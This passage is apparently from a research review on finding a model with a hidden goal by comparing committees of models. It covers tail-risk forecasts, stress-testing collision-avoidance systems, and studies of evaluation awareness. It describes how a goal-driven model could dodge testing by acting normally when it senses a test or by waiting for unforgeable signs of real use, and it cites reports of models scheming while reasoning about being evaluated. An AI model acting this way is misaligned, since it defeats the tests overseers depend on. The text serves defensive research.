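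In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some errors were much larger, which raised the average error to 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for Jones and colleagues' method.

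The forecast assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones and that the top of the sample already follows the pattern of the extreme tail. Both assumptions are reasonable for many attempts at the same kind of misuse, but they fail for a trigger. If one request in a million switches on a behaviour that is otherwise absent, the ten highest values among 1,000 ordinary requests contain no trace of it, and the forecast misses the jump in risk. Extrapolating a committee's disagreement scores would have the same weakness, because the top ten would be ordinary disagreements and the forecast would predict more of those.

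A second model can provide information about a suspect model's rare outputs that samples from the suspect alone do not. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri mix the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version altered to stop refusing harmful requests. They measure how often the mixture complies when the altered model has a large share, then reduce that share step by step. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line, which they extend to estimate the rate for the original model alone. On 200 harmful requests, this method identified those the model would sometimes comply with as well as ordinary sampling did, using up to 30 times fewer samples.

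The straight line was observed for these two models and might not hold for others. A commenter on the post also objected that the second model may fail in a different way. If the altered model insults people with one word and the original prefers another, mixing in the altered model gives no information about how often the original uses its own word. For refusals, developers can easily make a suitable second model by removing the safeguards. For a hidden goal, they would need a model that openly pursues that goal, so they would already have to know what it is.

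## Long interactions and models that notice the test

Most of the searches so far give every member the same single input and compare their answers. A system that drives a car or works through a long task receives a series of inputs, each of which depends partly on what the system has already done. Even if two members start in the same situation, their later answers may soon be responses to different inputs.

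Even very similar members soon end up in different situations. If two members choose different actions in 2% of the situations they share, the chance that they have acted identically for T steps is 0.98ᵀ, which is 36% after 50 steps and 2% after 200. The first difference may be harmless, such as opening two files in a different order, and still cause every later difference. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so even two runs of the same model diverge. A large difference between two finished conversations is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the members.

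### Comparing members in the same state

One remedy is to record the situations that one member passes through and ask the others what they would do in each. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, used this idea to show people how two reinforcement-learning agents differ. Their program works as follows:

1. Run one agent, the leader, and at every step ask the other agent which action it would take.
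2. When the two choose differently, let the other agent act alone for a few steps and record where it ends up. The limit was five steps in the game Frogger and ten in a simulation of motorway driving.
3. Return the other agent to the state where they differed, and follow the leader again until the next difference.
4. After ten runs, swap the agents' roles and repeat.

The swap matters because the leader determines which states the program visits.

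Many of the differences are harmless. One car may overtake on the left and the other on the right, and both may then reach the same place. Amitai and Amir therefore rank each difference by where it leads. Each agent has learned an estimate of how much reward it can expect from a given state. They rescale these estimates to run from 0 to 1 and add the two agents' estimates together to get a value V for each state. If s₁ is the last state on the leader's path and s₂ the last on the other agent's, the score is:

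Importance = | V(s₁) − V(s₂) |

Suppose the agents value s₁ at 0.9 and 0.8, and s₂ at 0.2 and 0.3. The totals are 1.7 and 0.5, so the importance is 1.2. Now suppose the agents have different goals: the leader values s₁ at 0.9 and s₂ at 0.2, while the other agent values them at 0.2 and 0.9. Both totals are 1.1, so the importance is zero. The score works well for finding differences in skill, but it can cancel out a difference in goals. Adding the sizes of the two agents' individual gaps would avoid this, giving 1.2 in the first case and 1.4 in the second.

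In Amitai and Amir's first study, 74 people watched short clips and chose the better of two Frogger agents. The three agents had average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. In all three pairings, people who saw clips of disagreements were significantly more likely to choose correctly than people who saw separate highlights of each agent. The second study is more relevant to goals, because 45 people had to identify how driving agents trained with different rewards behaved. People who saw the disagreement clips did significantly better in only one of two comparisons. Amitai and Amir attribute most of that advantage to chance, because the highlights of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane.

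*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses the same procedure, but after each disagreement it follows the two agents separately for a set number of steps and compares the states they reach. This gives some evidence of what each agent prefers as well as what it does.

These methods have two weaknesses when used to find a goal-driven member. Branches of five or ten steps are too short to reveal a slow plan, and longer ones take much more compute. Following each of 50 disagreements for 200 more steps adds 10,000 steps to a run. The member also spends most of its time in situations that another member created. If its plan depends on its own earlier actions, those actions will be missing from the recording.

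### Searching for the sequence of events

A recording contains only the situations that a leader happened to reach. *Differential adaptive stress testing* instead searches for a sequence of events on which one system fails and another does not. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to two systems that warn pilots of other aircraft and tell them to climb, descend or level off. Airliners already carried the older system, TCAS, while its replacement, ACAS X, was a prototype under test.

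Lee and colleagues ran two copies of a flight simulator side by side, each with two aircraft on converging paths. Both aircraft used ACAS X in one copy and TCAS in the other. A statistical model built from US radar records supplied the starting positions and the pilots' random manoeuvres. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, but took five seconds to react to the first one and three seconds for later ones. A failure was a near mid-air collision, with the aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

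The search needed no access to the inside of either system. It controlled only the random seeds, numbers that fix the simulator's random choices, so repeating a sequence of seeds replays the same encounter. For each starting position, the program repeated these steps 3,000 times:

1. Start both simulators from the same position.
2. At each time step, give both simulators the same seed. At a point the search has visited before, choose the seed with the highest value of Q + c·√(ln N / n). Q estimates the reward that follows from the seed, N is the number of visits to this point, n is the number of times the search has tried this seed there, and c sets how strongly the search favours seeds it has rarely tried.
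3. Add new seeds slowly, keeping the number at each point to about 0.5·N^0.85, or 177 after 1,000 visits.
4. On reaching a new point, choose seeds at random until the encounter ends, after at most 50 steps.
5. Use the total reward to update the estimates along the path.

This method is called Monte Carlo tree search. Let e₁ be 1 if the ACAS X aircraft nearly collide and 0 otherwise, let d₁ be their closest distance, and let e₂ and d₂ be the same for TCAS. With a fixed bonus R, the reward at the end of an encounter is:

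R·(e₁ − e₂) − (1 − e₁)·d₁ + (1 − e₂)·d₂

The distances guide the search before it has found any failure. The reward is 1,400 if the ACAS X aircraft pass 600 feet apart and the TCAS aircraft 2,000 feet apart, and zero if both pairs pass at 600 feet. At every earlier step, the search also receives the logarithm of the probability of the events in each simulator. Without this term, the search could produce failures by making the pilots do absurd things. Even with the term, Lee and colleagues had to add a penalty for pilots who accelerated hard against an instruction, because the developers already knew about that kind of failure.

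They searched 2,700 starting positions, which took about three hours each on a single processor, and kept the ten best encounters from each. Of these 27,000, 28 contained a near-collision when the aircraft used ACAS X, from only ten starting positions. A longer article, *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), also reports the reverse search, for encounters in which TCAS fails and ACAS X does not. That search found 39 near-collisions from 22 starting positions. Comparing starting positions is fairer, because several encounters from the same start may be variants of one fault. The lower count for ACAS X agrees with large-scale simulations in which it made near-collisions 17% to 54% less likely than TCAS did.

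In one encounter, two aircraft were closing vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X instructed both pilots to level off, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilots could comply. ACAS X then strengthened its instructions in the same directions, which brought the aircraft back together. TCAS gave no instruction, and the aircraft passed safely. In an encounter from the reverse search, TCAS gave its first instructions just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, then reversed them, and the pilots' delays led to two more crossings and a near-collision. ACAS X avoided the near-collision by giving its instructions slightly earlier and keeping to them.

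The shared seed keeps the random events the same only while the two systems behave alike. After they diverge, the simulated pilots may make different random manoeuvres, so luck may explain part of the difference in outcome. A tester could check this by restarting both systems from the point where they first diverged and running each many times with new seeds. If near-collisions followed one system's decision in 40% of runs and the other's in 1%, the difference between the decisions would be the likely cause.

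The same search could in principle run on a committee of language models with simulated users and tools, with one member in place of ACAS X and the others in place of TCAS. Near-collisions have an exact definition and a natural measure of distance, but a tester looking for a hidden goal doesn't know which outcome the goal would lead to. The tester could watch for broad changes, such as who ends up with money or access to a computer, but would miss a goal that affected something else. The search would also need many replies, up to 300,000 for one starting position with 3,000 repetitions, 50 steps and two models.

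### How well models recognise tests

Some of the encounters Lee and colleagues found were extremely unlikely, but that could not change how a collision-avoidance program behaved. A language model, however, may treat a strange situation as a sign that it is being tested. The ability to tell an evaluation from real use is called *evaluation awareness*. A goal-driven member with this ability could answer as its peers do whenever it recognised a test, which would keep the disagreement score low on the inputs meant to expose it.

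In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in twelve models. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, covering both ordinary chat and longer tasks such as programming. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions about whether it came from an evaluation. They chose the questions for each model separately from a list of twenty, because questions that worked well for one model could work poorly for another. A transcript's score was the share of questions to which the model answered "evaluation".

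The AUC, here the probability that a random evaluation scores higher than a random real transcript, rose from 0.76 to 0.89 across three Anthropic models, from 0.78 to 0.83 across three from OpenAI, and from 0.76 to 0.87 between two from Google. Each company's newest model had its highest AUC, so later models may do better still. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which used 1,000 transcripts and found AUCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

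These figures measure how well a model can recognise tests when asked. Li and colleagues regard them as an upper bound on what it would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly. A goal-driven member might answer dishonestly, so a low score would not show that it had failed to recognise the tests.

Counting how often models mention a test without being asked gives a lower bound on how often they recognise one. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, as reporting that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. They also cite Anthropic's finding that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that do not write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but this is weak evidence of how often they recognise them.

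The important number for a disagreement search is how often a test looks real enough for the member to act on its goal. If one test in 20 looks real enough, and the tests are independent, 59 tests give a 95% chance of catching the member. If only one in 100,000 does, the same chance requires about 300,000 tests. An AUC of 0.89 is compatible with either rate, because it averages over all pairs of transcripts and provides little information about the most convincing tests. Tests written by one program are also not independent, since they may all share the same telltale signs.

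Inputs constructed by a search are especially likely to look artificial. The search could partly correct this on its own if the member became less cautious as inputs looked more realistic. The member's answers would then differ more from its peers' on more realistic inputs, and the disagreement score would lead the search towards those inputs. If the member's behaviour changed only at a sharp threshold, the score would not guide the search towards realism.

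Testers can also start from real conversations, removing the last reply and having each committee member write a new one. Williams and colleagues proposed this method in 2025. Li and colleagues examined it and found that the rest of the conversation still shows traces of the original model. Six models judged real-use transcripts written by all six. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. After up to nine messages were rewritten, the writer's identity still explained between 8.4% and 11.3%. A committee test based on one model's recordings could therefore look more artificial than a test based on another's, so testers should use recordings from several models.

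A model that recognises a test can also cause a false alarm. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it realises that its actions have no consequences. If only one member did this, its odd-one-out score would be high even though it might behave well in real use.

### Separating recognition from wording

Models also change their answers when someone rephrases a question, so if a model answers differently when a prompt mentions a test, the mention may not be the cause. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, designed a paired experiment to separate the two effects. They wrote two versions of each of 20 requests, mostly about harmful or borderline subjects, and presented each version as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, and as a standalone request. Each model answered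 every combination seven times, giving 840 answers per model. Another model judged the answers without seeing how the request had been presented.

OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, gave these results:

| Presentation | Refusals | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 59.3% | 3.6% |
| Live user | 55.0% | 7.1% |
| Standalone request | 47.5% | 6.4% |

Refusals were more common in the evaluation version than in the standalone version, and harmful compliance was less common in the evaluation version than in the live version. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in refusals between the evaluation and live versions was not. A single request produced 29 of the 48 harmful answers, so the compliance figures depend heavily on a few items.

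The other four instruction-trained models refused more often when the request appeared to come from a live user. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate was 19.6 percentage points higher in the live version than in the evaluation version. The base version of OLMo-3, before its instruction training, also refused more often in the live version, by 10.7 points. Ordinary training can therefore reverse how a model responds to the word "evaluation", and the reversal is not evidence of a hidden goal.

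The differences between model families are less certain than the OLMo result. When Burnat and Davidson used a second judge from a different company, only the difference between OLMo and Llama-3.1-8B remained significant. They left a direct comparison of the effects of presentation and rewording on the answers to a larger study. The design can separate the two effects, but the pilot does not yet show that presentation matters more. The phrase "safety evaluation" also mentions safety, which might make a model more careful whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

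These results mean that mentioning a test can create or hide disagreement between committee members that have no goals. Moving from the live version to the evaluation version changes the gap in refusal rates between Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo by about 24 points. A search could therefore run each suspicious input in both versions. A member that matched its peers in the evaluation version but differed from them in the live version would deserve closer attention. However, the label might not change a capable member's behavior, since anyone could have typed it.

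### Conditions that a tester cannot reproduce

A cautious goal-driven member might act only when it had evidence that its answer would have real effects. The tester writes everything the member reads in a test and can invent a date or a news report as easily as copy a true one, so waiting for evidence of this kind protects the member only until a tester thinks of including it. The signed messages described earlier are infeasible to forge, and the records of a large project are hard to fake because thousands of their details have to agree. No invented situation will expose a member that waits for evidence like these messages or records, though the member must then behave well in every real situation that lacks such evidence.

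One reply is that if a predictor has no memory and its weights are fixed, the probability it gives to each answer depends only on the text of the query. It therefore cannot treat a customer's query differently from an exact copy sent by a tester. A tester who cannot forge a signed message can still record a genuine one and replay it to the whole committee.

This reply is correct but limited. A tester can copy a query only after someone has sent it, and by then the member may already have done the harm. To catch the problem earlier, the tester still has to find the query, which is the original problem. If the member chooses its answers partly at random and departs from its peers once in 1,000 tries, the tester needs about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing a departure, unless the tester can read the probabilities directly. The reply is weaker still for an agent that keeps notes and uses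 live services, because an exact copy of its input would have to include those notes and everything the services returned.

Another reply is that investigators can compare internal features as well as outputs. A member that hides its goal during tests has to represent whatever triggers the hiding in its activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it examined, with an AUC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Such a probe can detect that a model recognizes a test even if the model never mentions it. But all six models had this internal distinction, so its presence does not distinguish a member with a hidden goal from an honest one. The probe may also have learned some other difference between the two sets of prompts,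 such as their subject or style.

Testing whether a member's answers depend on the distinction would be more informative. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which strengthening or removing the internal directions linked to evaluation awareness changed how safely models behaved. Investigators with access to the weights could suppress these directions in every member of a committee, run the same inputs again, and look for one member whose answers change while the others' stay the same. Burnat and Davidson's results suggest that honest members' answers would also change somewhat, and not all in the same way, so investigators would first need to measure that ordinary variation.

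Suppressing a member's recognition of tests should expose it if it acts on its goal unless something looks like a test. If it instead waits for positive proof of real use, removing its suspicion does not supply that proof, and it will keep answering as its peers do. The features that represent its goal may then stay inactive throughout the test, in which case a crosscoder or any other comparison of activations would have little to detect.
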